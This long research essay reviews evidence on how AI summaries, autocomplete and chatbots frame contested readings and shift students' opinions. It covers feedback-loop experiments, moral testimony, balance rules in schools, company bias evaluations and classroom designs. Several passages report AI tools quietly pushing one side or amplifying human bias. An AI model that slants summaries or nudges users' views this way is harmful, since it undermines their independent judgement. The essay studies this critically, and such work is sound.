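In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) compared the influence of a biased AI with that of other people. They first showed 50 adults sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

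The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classed 65% of new sets as sad. Another group of people saw the first group's answers before judging new sets. They answered "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly more often than the first group did.

The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were so inconsistent. When a network has little else to learn from, it can match more of the answers by favouring the more common one. When the network was trained on accurate labels with a 3% bias towards sadness, its bias stayed at 3%, but when the labels were random with the same bias, it classified every set as sad.

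In the main test, four new groups of 50 people each judged 300 sets. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw a partner's answer and could then change theirs. The partner's answers came from either the network or the second group of people, and the researchers sometimes misled participants about the source. The last column of the table counts only the answers participants gave before they saw their partner's, so it measures what they had learned from earlier rounds.

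| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed | Rise in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Comparing the first row with the last exaggerates the difference between AI and human influence, because the network was also more biased than the people. It is fairer to compare groups that saw answers from the same source under different labels. People changed their minds nearly three times as often when they thought human answers came from an AI. The label's effect on what they learned is less certain. Their bias grew faster over the session when they believed their partner was an AI, but the average difference could be due to chance.

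The human partner was also not much like a teacher. Participants thought they were seeing one stranger's answers, but Glickman and Sharot had drawn six answers from each of 50 people. This mixture was probably less consistent than any one person's answers. A teacher can lean the same way for a whole term, and her students have more reason to trust her than to trust a stranger. The experiment therefore can't show that an AI would influence students more than their teacher does.

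In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points. While people worked with it, their estimates averaged 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 before. Another algorithm was always right and reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The two algorithms had about equal influence relative to how people had done alone, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

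The third experiment tested something closer to a social opinion. Participants saw photographs of six people of different races and sexes and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator. White men appeared in 85% of these pictures. Afterwards, participants chose the white man 38% of the time, up from 32%. There was no significant change among people who saw abstract patterns instead. The experiment did not test pictures from a human source, so stock photographs with the same imbalance might have had the same effect.

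These results show that people can absorb a bias and apply it to new cases, but the results are weak evidence about opinions on rent control. Someone who has seen 12 faces for half a second has little information and may sensibly assume that a computer is better at the task. A student with a 20-page essay can examine the author's reasons, and he has less reason to trust a computer's answer on whether a tenant's claim outweighs a newcomer's. Glickman and Sharot also didn't test how long the bias lasted.

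The persuasion research by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues is more relevant to opinions, and it also found that AI changed people's views more than human persuaders did. But both the AI and the humans were openly trying to persuade, whereas summaries usually aren't meant to, and the human persuaders weren't the participants' teachers.

### When it is rational to take someone's word

Influence of this kind isn't always bad, because nobody can work everything out alone. Epistemic dependence means holding a belief because of someone else's knowledge or reasoning, without having the reasons oneself. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that this dependence is often more rational than thinking for oneself.

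Hardwig argues that if a layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, then the layperson has good reasons to believe the claim too, even if he could never follow the expert's evidence. Hardwig believes in relativity, for example, although he struggled with first-year calculus.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was worked out. Building the equipment and collecting the data took about 100 person-years. Someone who believed only what they had checked would miss most of what is known and hold cruder beliefs about the rest.

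Hardwig's argument has limits that matter for contested readings. It covers only claims for which there can be evidence, and the chain of trust has to end with someone who has that evidence. When experts disagree, laypeople should suspend judgement or admit that they have no rational basis for choosing. They may also refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or dishonest. Bias matters less between equals, because they can test each other's arguments themselves.

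By this standard, the student can reasonably trust a chatbot's explanation of what a rent cap is, since chatbots are usually right about such things, but not its estimate of how much caps reduce the supply of homes, because economists disagree about that. Asking his lecturer wouldn't solve that problem, although he could more easily find out what she has studied and what her colleagues think of her work. If he read the essay, he could check the chatbot's summary of the argument instead of relying on it to be fair.

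One reply to Hardwig is that a community needs some people who think for themselves. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén defends this ideal for experts. If ten economists reach the same conclusion separately, their agreement is better evidence than if nine of them copied the tenth. Students aren't experts, but a seminar relies on them in a similar way. If six students got their reading of the essay from the same summary, their agreement that it is about housing supply is very weak evidence.

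### Moral questions and understanding

Even if economists agreed about rent control, someone would still have to decide how to weigh a tenant's claim to stay against a newcomer's claim. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that moral questions like this one call for understanding, which another person's word can't supply. Her *Moral Testimony* (2013) restates the argument and reviews the replies.

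Her target is pure moral testimony, in which someone states a moral conclusion without giving reasons. Most people would happily take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer. It seems odder to believe that eating them is wrong only because the friend says so, even if the friend is right.

Hills describes moral understanding as a set of abilities, which take practice to develop. Suppose a student believes it is wrong to evict a long-standing tenant to raise the rent. If he understands why, he can follow someone else's explanation and give one in his own words. He can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, give the reasons when told the conclusion, and do both for a similar case, such as evicting a shopkeeper who has traded from the same building for thirty years.

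Understanding is useful because it helps people judge new cases that differ from the last one. Hills also thinks it matters morally. A shopkeeper who gives customers the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

Other philosophers think she asks too much. Karen Jones gives the example of Peter, who opposes sexism but often fails to recognise it. When the women he knows call a man sexist and Peter can't see why, Jones thinks he should take their word for it. Julia Markovits compares moral advice with medical advice. A patient who takes a medicine because a competent doctor recommended it acts for a good reason, and someone who follows reliable moral advice may too.

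Paulina Sliwa suspects that the examples make moral testimony seem worse than it is. They often involve someone who doesn't know whether killing innocent people is wrong. That ignorance is disturbing, but asking for help is a sensible response to it. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) makes the milder objection that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad.

Hills accepts some of this. She allows that children, and adults whose own judgement is badly biased, may trust moral testimony, and she has no objection to advice that a person weighs for himself. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* raises the separate problem that her list of abilities leaves no room for personal experience. A student whose family has been evicted may understand something about the rent control debate that he would find hard to explain.

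None of this makes an AI inherently worse than a teacher. A lecturer who says that tenants' claims come first without giving reasons is also offering pure moral testimony. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation*, distinguishes teaching that passes on second-hand knowledge from teaching that leaves the learner with first-hand knowledge. Teachers and chatbots can both do either.

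AI summaries can imply that some points matter more than others without justifying it, even though they usually give the author's reasons and so look harmless by this standard. If three of a summary's five bullets are about housing supply, for example, the summary implies that supply matters most. A student may weigh every argument in it carefully and still take its priorities on trust. The same is true of the lecturer's title for the week, but students can ask her in the seminar why she chose it.

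### The calculator comparison

A student can trust a calculator without understanding its circuits because it gives the same answer every time and its method is well tested. A 2025 article in Scientific American argues that worries about AI resemble earlier ones about calculators, including one professor's question about what students would do when the battery ran out. Everill (2025), in *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math*, reports that advocates now use the comparison to justify AI for reading too.

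*The calculator analogy* (2026) accepts part of the comparison. Calculators helped most when teachers designed lessons around them, to explore a concept, for instance, and less when pupils used them only for drills or checking answers. Well-resourced schools gained most because they could provide that kind of teaching. AI may follow the same pattern. If so, a reading assistant would widen the gap between students who have a teacher to discuss the essay with and those who don't.

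But the paper concludes that the analogy is insufficient. A language model takes over more of the work than a calculator does. It also gives polished answers that look finished, and it can answer a good question wrongly, so the user has more checking to do.

The University of Western Australia's *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'* adds that comparing AI to a calculator makes it sound harmless and encourages people to adopt it uncritically. For contested readings, the most important difference is that a calculator's output contains no view of the subject. Two calculators will give the same figure for a £1,000 rent under a 3% cap, and that figure won't imply that the tenant matters less than the supply of homes. A study guide is a closer comparison because someone has chosen what to include.

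### Rules that teachers already follow

Schools have dealt with one-sided framing for decades, and their rules give some idea of what to ask of an AI. In 1976, when German educators were deeply divided over how to teach politics, a regional agency held a conference in Beutelsbach. The resulting Beutelsbach consensus has three principles. Teachers must not overwhelm students with an opinion and so stop them from forming their own. Whatever is controversial among scholars or in politics should be taught as controversial. Students should also learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests in it, and to look for ways to influence it.

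The consensus doesn't require neutrality about everything. bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, marked its fiftieth anniversary with a campaign called "Not Neutral" to stress that civic education stands for democracy and human rights. Some educators have revised the third principle so that students consider other people's interests and the common good.

Reinhardt notes that educators also use the consensus to judge textbooks, so it is natural to apply it to an AI reading assistant. The first principle would rule out suggestions that quietly push one side while a student writes, as the biased autocomplete did. Under the second, an assistant could summarise the rent control essay as a one-sided argument, but it should also explain why other people disagree. The third would require more than a summary, perhaps asking the student how a rent cap would affect him, and then how it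 would affect someone still looking for a flat.

English law imposes a similar duty. Under section 407 of the *Education Act 1996*, local authorities, governing bodies and head teachers must take reasonably practicable steps to offer pupils "a balanced presentation of opposing views" on political issues. Parliament first passed the rule in 1986, according to New Law Journal. It covers pupils at state-maintained schools and in activities those schools organise, and similar rules apply to academies and independent schools. The guidance doesn't cover universities. A pupil who chooses to use a chatbot at home seems to fall outside the law's wording, but an assistant that a school provides for lessons would be harder to exclude.

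According to the guidance, balance doesn't require equal time for every view. Where practical, pupils should meet at least two significantly different perspectives, and teachers may criticise either. A class can spend several lessons on socialism alone, provided the teacher doesn't promote it and pupils know that people disagree about it. An assistant could therefore meet the standard without making every author sound moderate. It could summarise an author's case for rent control as strongly as the author makes it, provided the pupils also learned about the case against.

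The harder requirement to meet is that teachers review resources thoroughly before using them. A teacher can check a handout once and give everyone the same copy, but an assistant writes its answers during the lesson, and they may differ from pupil to pupil. The teacher could review one summary in advance and give it to the whole class, but every pupil would then get the same framing. Or she could test the assistant with likely questions and read a sample of its answers afterwards.

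All these rules depend on deciding which questions are open. The philosopher Michael Hand proposes that teachers should present a question as open only if reasonable people could hold opposing views after considering the evidence and arguments. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who study how American schools teach politics, give more weight to whether a policy question is being publicly debated, for example in elections, courts or legislatures. The two tests can conflict. If voters were about to decide on a policy with no good argument for it, Hand would have teachers explain why it was mistaken, while Hess and McAvoy's test would favour a debate.

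Under the English guidance, which combines elements of both, teachers should present the evidence for human-caused climate change as fact but treat the question of what to do about it as political. Similarly, an assistant could state the terms of a city's rent law as fact, present the size of its effect on housing supply as disputed among economists, and let the student decide whose claim comes first.

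To follow Hand's test, an assistant would have to judge which arguments stand up to scrutiny. To follow Hess and McAvoy's, it would need current information about what people are debating where the student lives, because those debates may have changed since its training. Teachers make these judgements too and sometimes get them wrong, but parents and colleagues can challenge them. If an AI company decides which questions its assistant treats as open, a teacher who disagrees may be able to change the assistant's instructions, but only if she notices that the company made a decision.

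## Can a fairer summary or a warning remove the effect?

AI companies have published some of these decisions, along with tests of how well their models follow them. Other researchers have tried to make summaries more representative or to warn readers. Most of this work measures the text a model produces, which may be a poor predictor of what readers think afterwards.

| Design | Tested on the model's text | Tested on readers' opinions |
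|---|---|---|
| Training for even-handedness | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Opinions in proportion | Yes, on tweets and reviews | No |
| Rival summaries side by side | One slant at a time | Not as a pair |
| Quotations with links | Not for framing | No |
| Labels and warnings | Not applicable | Yes, with mixed results |

### Training a model to be even-handed

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes two ways the company tries to make its model, Claude, less partisan. Claude's standing instructions tell it to avoid volunteering political opinions, to prefer neutral terms and to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise. During training, Anthropic also rewards answers that match a written list of character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could tell whether Claude is liberal or conservative.

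A student who wants to understand the rent control essay would benefit from a summary that the essay's author would recognise. Another of Claude's traits, that it is "not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives", suits a classroom less well. According to Reinhardt, a civics teacher whose students all agree should push them to challenge their views.

To test the result, Anthropic gives a model pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite sides, such as requests for persuasive essays for and against a policy. A second model compares the two responses for depth, helpfulness and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low. Across 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without their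 usual standing instructions, which may have affected their scores.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. When GPT-5 graded a sample, the two models agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response was neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked.

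A model tested on pairs of prompts can score high even if each answer is one-sided, provided the two answers in a pair are equally good. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than the other models, but in only 46% of its responses. Leaving them out is reasonable when the prompt asks for a persuasive essay, but a student usually types only one prompt of the pair and never sees the other answer.

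The test can also miss a frame that both answers share. If a model argued both for and against rent control entirely in terms of housing supply, it could score 100% without mentioning neighbourhoods.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses five questions on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. It gave higher scores to answers that dismissed the user's view, amplified it, presented political opinions as the model's own, covered only one side when the user hadn't asked for that, or refused without good reason.

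Among the older models, GPT-4o had a worst-case bias score of 0.107 and o3 had one of 0.138. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than its predecessors'. The models did well on neutral or mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. A student who types an angry question about landlords is therefore more likely to get a slanted answer than one who asks calmly.

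OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones.

Both companies tested mainly American politics, and OpenAI left out web search, where the choice of sources can create a slant. None of the task types Anthropic names involves summarising a text the user supplied. The scores are for models from 2025. Anthropic has kept testing newer models for even-handedness, and those may do better. But companies that build products on Claude don't have to follow Anthropic's standards for political answers, so a reading assistant that a school buys could behave differently.

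Neither test measured readers' opinions. The nearest evidence is the social media task in Velez and colleagues' study, where a positive account left people more favourable than a balanced one did. Using the balanced account would have avoided that difference, but it may have shifted opinions too.

### Giving each opinion its share

Students also use AI to summarise collections of opinions, such as the posts on a class discussion board. A fair summary of these might give each opinion space in proportion to how many people hold it, but an instruction to be "balanced" doesn't make this clear to a model.

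In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tested a more concrete instruction, called frequency-framed prompting. The prompt tells the model to work out how many of, say, eight product reviews are positive and how many negative, then write a summary that reflects those numbers. The idea comes from research which found that people handle statistics better when they are framed as "out of 100 cases, how many?" than as probabilities.

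The researchers gave five models 900 sets of eight product reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly split between two opinions, and the rest were split three to one in either direction. To score a summary, they broke it into statements containing one opinion each and compared the mix of opinions with that in the source. If six of the eight reviews were positive, for example, a summary with four statements should have three positive ones.

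Prompting the models to count the opinions before summarizing them had mixed results by itself. It worked better when the researchers added an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" or "be fair with your output", and the improvement was clearest for larger models and lopsided sets of opinions. In one example, the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, skipped the counting. Summaries were fairest when the researchers supplied the true counts, so part of the difficulty seems to be counting correctly. Supplying the counts would be less useful for students, since a student who had already counted the opinions would have less need of a summary.

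The models did worse on the political tweets. Under almost every prompt, about two-thirds of the tweet summaries were unfair on one measure. Two-thirds of the sets of tweets were lopsided, so this is the result you would expect if the models wrote much the same mix of opinions whatever the tweets contained.

For an essay by one author, a model could allot space by counting pages instead of people. The rent control author spends four of her 20 pages on landlords who sell, so that point would get one of the five bullets instead of three, which would be a clear improvement. But she might argue in one paragraph that a home is unlike other goods, and a summary based on page counts would probably leave that argument out, even if the rest of her case depends on it.

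### When the evidence is lopsided

Giving both sides equal space can mislead students about facts. If 18 of 20 studies find that a city's rent cap reduced the number of rental homes and two find no change, a summary with two bullets for each result would make the researchers seem evenly divided. Similarly, the search page about raw milk in Xu and colleagues' experiment gave benefits and harms equal space, although the evidence for the harms is much stronger.

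Anthropic's test could reward this mistake, because its grader checks for similarly strong evidence on both sides. A model that accurately reported strong evidence for one view and weak evidence for the other might lose marks. Anthropic separately instructs Claude to be accurate and to present several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus, but someone still has to judge where consensus exists.

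Dividing the space nine to one wouldn't necessarily be right either. The two dissenting studies might be the only ones that compared the city with a similar city without a cap. Agreement among studies about housing supply also can't show whether a tenant's claim to stay outweighs a newcomer's claim to move in. A summary could report how strong the evidence on housing supply is and give the main answers to the moral question comparable space. Using the nine-to-one split for both would make the moral question look nearly settled.

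### Rival summaries side by side

An assistant could also show two summaries of the same essay with different emphases:

> The author argues that tenants have a claim to stay in neighbourhoods where they have built their lives. She accepts that caps may leave fewer homes to rent, but thinks the tenants' claim matters more.

> The author defends rent caps while accepting that they lead some landlords to sell. Her case depends on putting the interests of current tenants above those of people looking for a home.

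Both are accurate. A student who sees them together can tell that someone chose the emphasis.

In the search experiment, benefit and harm summaries moved attitudes by about the same amount in opposite directions. If the two effects added up, readers who saw both would end up with almost the same attitude they started with. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI summaries, and the effects may not cancel out. Readers might be influenced more by the summary they read first, or by the one they already agree with. The model might also write one side better, as GPT-5 seemed to in Kennedy and colleagues' test.

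More views also take more effort to use. People who saw three AI interpretations of a poem wrote slightly weaker explanations than people who saw one. This suggests that adding summaries won't automatically improve a student's thinking, although the experiment didn't measure opinions on a disputed question.

Two summaries can also leave out the same thing. Neither summary above mentions the author's point that tenants bargain from a weak position. A student who carefully compares them may become more confident that he has seen her whole argument.

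### Quotations and links

Quoting the author avoids some of the changes a model introduces when it rewords her. For example, quoting her statement that caps "may have left fewer homes to rent" preserves her uncertainty. Ordinary software can also check that the quoted words appear in the essay, so the student doesn't have to trust the model for that.

An exact quotation can still mislead. "Some landlords respond by selling" might be the author's exact words, but alone in a bullet point it looks like her argument rather than her concession. A link can solve this if it opens the whole passage, including her reply. The summary could also introduce the quotation with "The author concedes that", although the model would first have to identify the concession.

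Links help only if students follow them, and most of the students Eaton interviewed didn't go back to the original. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people still felt that their knowledge was shallow when links were added to the AI summaries. None of this shows whether quotations or links would reduce a shift in opinion. They seem most useful to a student who already suspects that a summary is slanted and wants to check it.

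### Labels and warnings

A label leaves the summary unchanged and relies on the reader to correct for its faults. Labels that only disclose AI authorship may do little, and they made no difference to how much readers of AI-written history remembered. They could also increase the AI's influence. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people changed their answers far more often when they thought another person's answers came from an AI. A label might instead reduce the AI's influence on someone who trusts AI less on moral questions than on faces.

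Warnings about bias have been tested more directly. A general warning did not protect people who wrote with biased autocomplete, and a warning that named a political side led people to resist even well-supported arguments.

A label about the particular summary might avoid both problems. For example, it could read "Three of these five bullets come from a passage where the author is answering an objection." But a system that could detect this could usually write a better summary instead. Such a label would be more useful when the student has deliberately asked for one side. "Arguments against only" at the top of a page of debate notes could stop the student from mistaking them for a fair overview when revising from them later.

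### What a balanced summary still decides

No summary can avoid framing, and even the writer of a balanced one has to decide what the sides are. A summary of rent control that lists what "supporters say" and what "opponents say" reduces the debate to whether to have caps at all. People who would cap rents only for elderly tenants don't fit on either side, nor do people who think the city should build homes itself. Adding their views would help, but a summary can't include every view and stay short.

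The essay also frames the issue, but its author has to defend her framing at length. A student who reads all 20 pages can see why she thinks neighbourhoods matter more than supply, but from a summary with equal bullets for each, he would learn only that both matter.

A balanced summary may also do the student's weighing for him. Suppose it ends like this:

> Rent caps protect current tenants but can discourage landlords from letting homes, so a sensible policy would combine moderate caps with new building.

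This compromise assumes that the two concerns deserve similar weight and that combining them is better than choosing between them. It sounds fair and might be good policy, but the author might reply that a tenant facing eviction this month can't wait for new housing to be built. A student who accepts the compromise has taken a position without noticing that he had a choice.

Removing that ending would leave the student more to decide. But if the summary matches every argument with its best reply, he still doesn't have to find an objection himself.

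### What official standards ask of classroom AI

England's official standards deal more with whether students do their own thinking than with whether the AI's framing is fair. The Department for Education published its *Generative AI* product safety standards in January 2025, mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges, and added the standards on cognitive development a year later.

Under these standards, a product should begin with hints or partial steps and ask learners to try the problem or explain what they currently understand. It shouldn't give final answers or complete worked examples by default, and it should show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also tell teachers how often learners use the system in place of their own thinking, for instance by pasting text into an answer box or accepting an autocomplete suggestion that is longer than a few words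 and fills most of the answer.

The 24-word suggestions in the autocomplete experiment could trigger such a report if a pupil used them for most of a short answer. But people who accepted none of the suggestions also moved towards the AI's position, so a record of what pupils accept would miss some of the influence.

The standards on manipulation cover teachers' tools as well as pupils'. They rule out sycophancy, flattery, misleading the user and "absolute, or unjustified confidence". A summary that changed "may have left fewer homes to rent" to "leaves fewer homes to rent" would arguably break the rule on confidence. But the standards don't require a product to represent opposing views on a contested topic, or set out how it should do so. Schools have to rely on the separate law and guidance on political balance for that.

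It is also unclear how far the cognitive development standards cover summaries. The department classes tools that summarise research papers as "research and writing aids". Its list of products covered by the standards includes digital assistants but not research and writing aids, although the department says the list is incomplete. The standards call for some friction, or a teacher's approval, before a pupil can switch from a coaching mode to a research and writing aid, where full solutions "may be more readily available". A pupil might therefore need permission to open the summariser, but could then get a finished summary.

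The minister said in the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit* that the standards "prevent AI acting as a substitute for cognitive development". This is better read as an aim than a result. The department calls the standards a minimum and expects to revise them as more evidence appears.

Companies may soon have a stronger reason to comply, because ministers set out plans in November 2026 for a government-run certification scheme. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that ministers may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join. Companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children" (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026).

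The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* asked for imagined products that meet the standards, break them or are hard to classify, to help people understand the standards before the consultation. An assistant that gives a pupil five accurate bullet points on an essay the pupil hasn't opened would be hard to classify. The bullets are close to a full solution if the task is to work out what the author is arguing, but they could count as a hint if the task is to write a reply to her.

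## Does it help to make students think before, or against, the AI?

Since every summary frames its subject, changing how students use summaries may help more than looking for a neutral one. Students could write down their own view first, give a reason before accepting the AI's advice, or argue against its answer. The most useful trial of these steps tested whether students could tell good AI advice from bad. Most of the others measured comprehension or how much students checked, and none measured opinions on a disputed question.

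### Writing down a view first

A student who writes "she thinks tenants have a claim to stay, and I half agree" before he opens the chatbot can compare its five bullet points with his own reading. If anchoring works as psychologists describe, his reading should become the anchor. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because in Vicente and Matute's experiment, classifying tissue samples alone first did not protect people from the AI's influence. But even if writing first doesn't protect the student, it leaves a record, without which neither he nor his teacher could tell that the bullet points had changed his reading.

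*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a classroom experiment in which students write before using AI. They spend about 30 minutes writing an essay alone, without sources or tools, on whether using AI changes what it means to learn. They then spend about an hour revising it with one of two chatbots, assigned at random. One diagnoses the student's argument and asks critical questions about it, and the other is a general educational chatbot. Both have instructions not to supply answers or essay text. Because every student writes first, the experiment can test the effect of the questioning but not the effect of writing first.

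### Giving a reason before accepting advice

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) ran an experiment in a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to take a position in a debate about how to design teaching and to propose data that could test that position. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving the proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another drew an illogical conclusion from the possible results.

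Researchers randomly assigned 64 students to write a brief reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion and 65 students just to accept or reject it.

| | Decision only | Decision with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Only the difference in the first row is clearly larger than chance would produce. It shows that students who gave reasons became more discerning, since they turned down more bad advice without turning down more good advice. Making students decide on each suggestion separately didn't help by itself. A third group could accept all the suggestions at once, and 32% did. All three groups saw a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes.

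Many of the reasons students gave were thin, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Among students who didn't accept everything, those asked for reasons spent a median of about five minutes on the decisions, compared with two minutes for the others. The extra time might explain some of the benefit, or the request for reasons might have made students suspect that something was wrong with the advice. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current chatbot would produce, so the acceptance rates don't show how often students take bad advice in ordinary use.

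Students' reasons for rejecting the fabricated theory show a risk in using this method with contested material. The most common reason, given by 24 students, was that the theory contradicted their hypothesis or had nothing to do with it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. One asked, "why would I propose evidence that goes against that?" These students were right to reject the theory, but the same reasoning would lead a supporter of rent control to reject a good objection to it. Only 14 students mentioned that the theory might be false, and some of them recognised the problem because they already knew the field. Tao and colleagues therefore worry that the method may help well-prepared students the most.

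A slanted summary is also harder to catch than a fabricated theory. When three of five bullets concern housing supply, the student can give a good reason for accepting each one. To catch the slant, he would need to answer a question about the whole list, such as whether the author would choose these as her main points.

### Taking notes, with more or less help

For *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 University of Michigan students who found note-taking difficult. Each student watched three lectures on language models, each about nine minutes long, with a different kind of AI help each time. The software supplied a transcript, a short summary roughly every 15 seconds, or a block of structured notes every minute or two. Students could drag any of this into their own notes, edit it or ignore it.

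On a test taken immediately afterwards without notes, students averaged 13.9 points with the short summaries, about 11.9 with the transcript and 10.3 with the structured notes. When they could revise their answers using their notes, they still scored higher with the short summaries than with the structured notes (15.3 to 12.1). Students edited 40% of the short summaries they used, but only 8% of the points they took from the structured notes.

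The most demanding option wasn't the best. Students found it hard to work through a transcript while the lecture carried on, whereas with the short summaries they had to choose and organise the points themselves. But every version included AI, so the experiment can't show whether any of them was better than ordinary note-taking.

*Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (Joshi and Vogel, 2025) found no such difference when people read. In three experiments, 26, 30 and 32 adults read documents of about 500 words and took a multiple-choice test two hours later. The first experiment compared a chat window with AI notes in the document's margin. The second compared AI summaries of passages the reader chose with AI summaries of passages the AI chose. The third compared six kinds of margin note, from a finished AI summary to notes that readers wrote without AI.

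None of the differences in comprehension was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in the third experiment, where the median score was 4 out of 6 with AI summaries and 5 with every other kind of note. Samples this small could easily miss a modest effect, but pilot tests with harder texts, and with a day's delay, also found no significant difference.

Readers felt the notes were more their own when they chose which passages to summarise, even though the AI wrote the summaries either way. The median rating was 50 on a 100-point scale when readers chose the passages and 7 when the AI did. Choosing the passages themselves took readers 39 seconds longer than using the automatic version. One participant complained that the automatic version summarised "not necessarily the areas I wanted it to".

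Choosing the passages from a contested reading matters because it gives the student back some control over the framing. If he picks the paragraph on neighbourhoods, the chatbot can't leave it out. But a student can feel that his notes are his own without having judged the argument for himself, and neither study tested whether students had done so. Notes also do little good if the student copies them from the AI, as many of the English history pupils did.

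### Arguing against the AI

In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026) gave 36 master's students in Sweden a choice of four disputed claims, such as that humans have an innate capacity for language. Each student had a chatbot argue for one claim, then had six days to write a rebuttal of at least 300 words without using AI. The researchers excluded one student who admitted that AI had written the rebuttal. The teacher gave the other 35 an average of 4.3 out of 5 for logic.

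Adewumi and colleagues conclude that the task promotes critical thinking, but they had no comparison group and no earlier work by the same students, so the scores show only that the students could do the task. The students might have argued just as well before the course, or against a text written by a person.

The scores also don't measure whether students treated the AI's argument fairly, because none of the six marking criteria covered that. The teacher noticed that one student had attacked a claim that had no basis in the AI's text, but still gave the reply a 4 for logic.

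Writing a rebuttal can persuade the student who writes it, as Janis and King found when students defended views they had been given. A student who has to attack a summary favouring rent control may talk himself out of supporting the policy. It would be safer to have him argue against the summary's emphasis, or write a few sentences for each side.

### Checking the sources

In *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, Ma, Yue and Li (2026) tracked the eye movements of 96 students at a vocational college while they worked on a problem about after-sales rules in online shopping, and then on a similar one. The researchers randomly assigned a third of the students to use ChatGPT, a third to use a search engine without AI features, and a third to use both. They told all the students to check their information.

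| | ChatGPT only | Search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time spent on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Students who tried to cross-check a claim | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Students who revised their answer | 31% | 59% | 78% |
| Time spent on both problems | 24.2 min | 29.1 min | 26.8 min |
| Average score on the second problem | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

Students with both tools checked more, scored higher, and took less than three minutes longer than those with only ChatGPT. Those with only ChatGPT trusted their tool the most and did worst on the second problem.

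The comparison was uneven, though, because students with only ChatGPT couldn't open web pages and could cross-check a claim only by asking ChatGPT for a second source. The quality of a student's sources also counted towards the score. Everyone kept the same tools for the second problem, so the scores don't measure what students could do alone.

The experiment measured students' checking and performance on problems where they could look up the relevant rules. Students who checked a summary of the rent control essay in the same way might notice a missing "may have", but not a slant created by what the summary leaves out.

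### Study modes

AI companies now offer chatbot modes that leave more of the work to students. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. It asks guiding questions suited to the student's goal and level, whereas ordinary ChatGPT usually answers the question, according to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025). Google's Guided Learning explains a concept in stages and checks the student's understanding along the way. Anthropic's Learning Mode for Claude also asks questions and encourages reflection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT*.

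At launch, study mode worked by giving the model extra standing instructions. OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

Guiding questions can frame a reading too. If a chatbot asks how landlords would respond to a cap, what happens to the number of homes and who then pays more, it directs the student to housing supply just as the three bullets did. Because he has to compose the answers himself, he may also persuade himself that supply is the central issue. A study mode might therefore preserve his practice in reasoning without preventing the chatbot from framing the issue for him.

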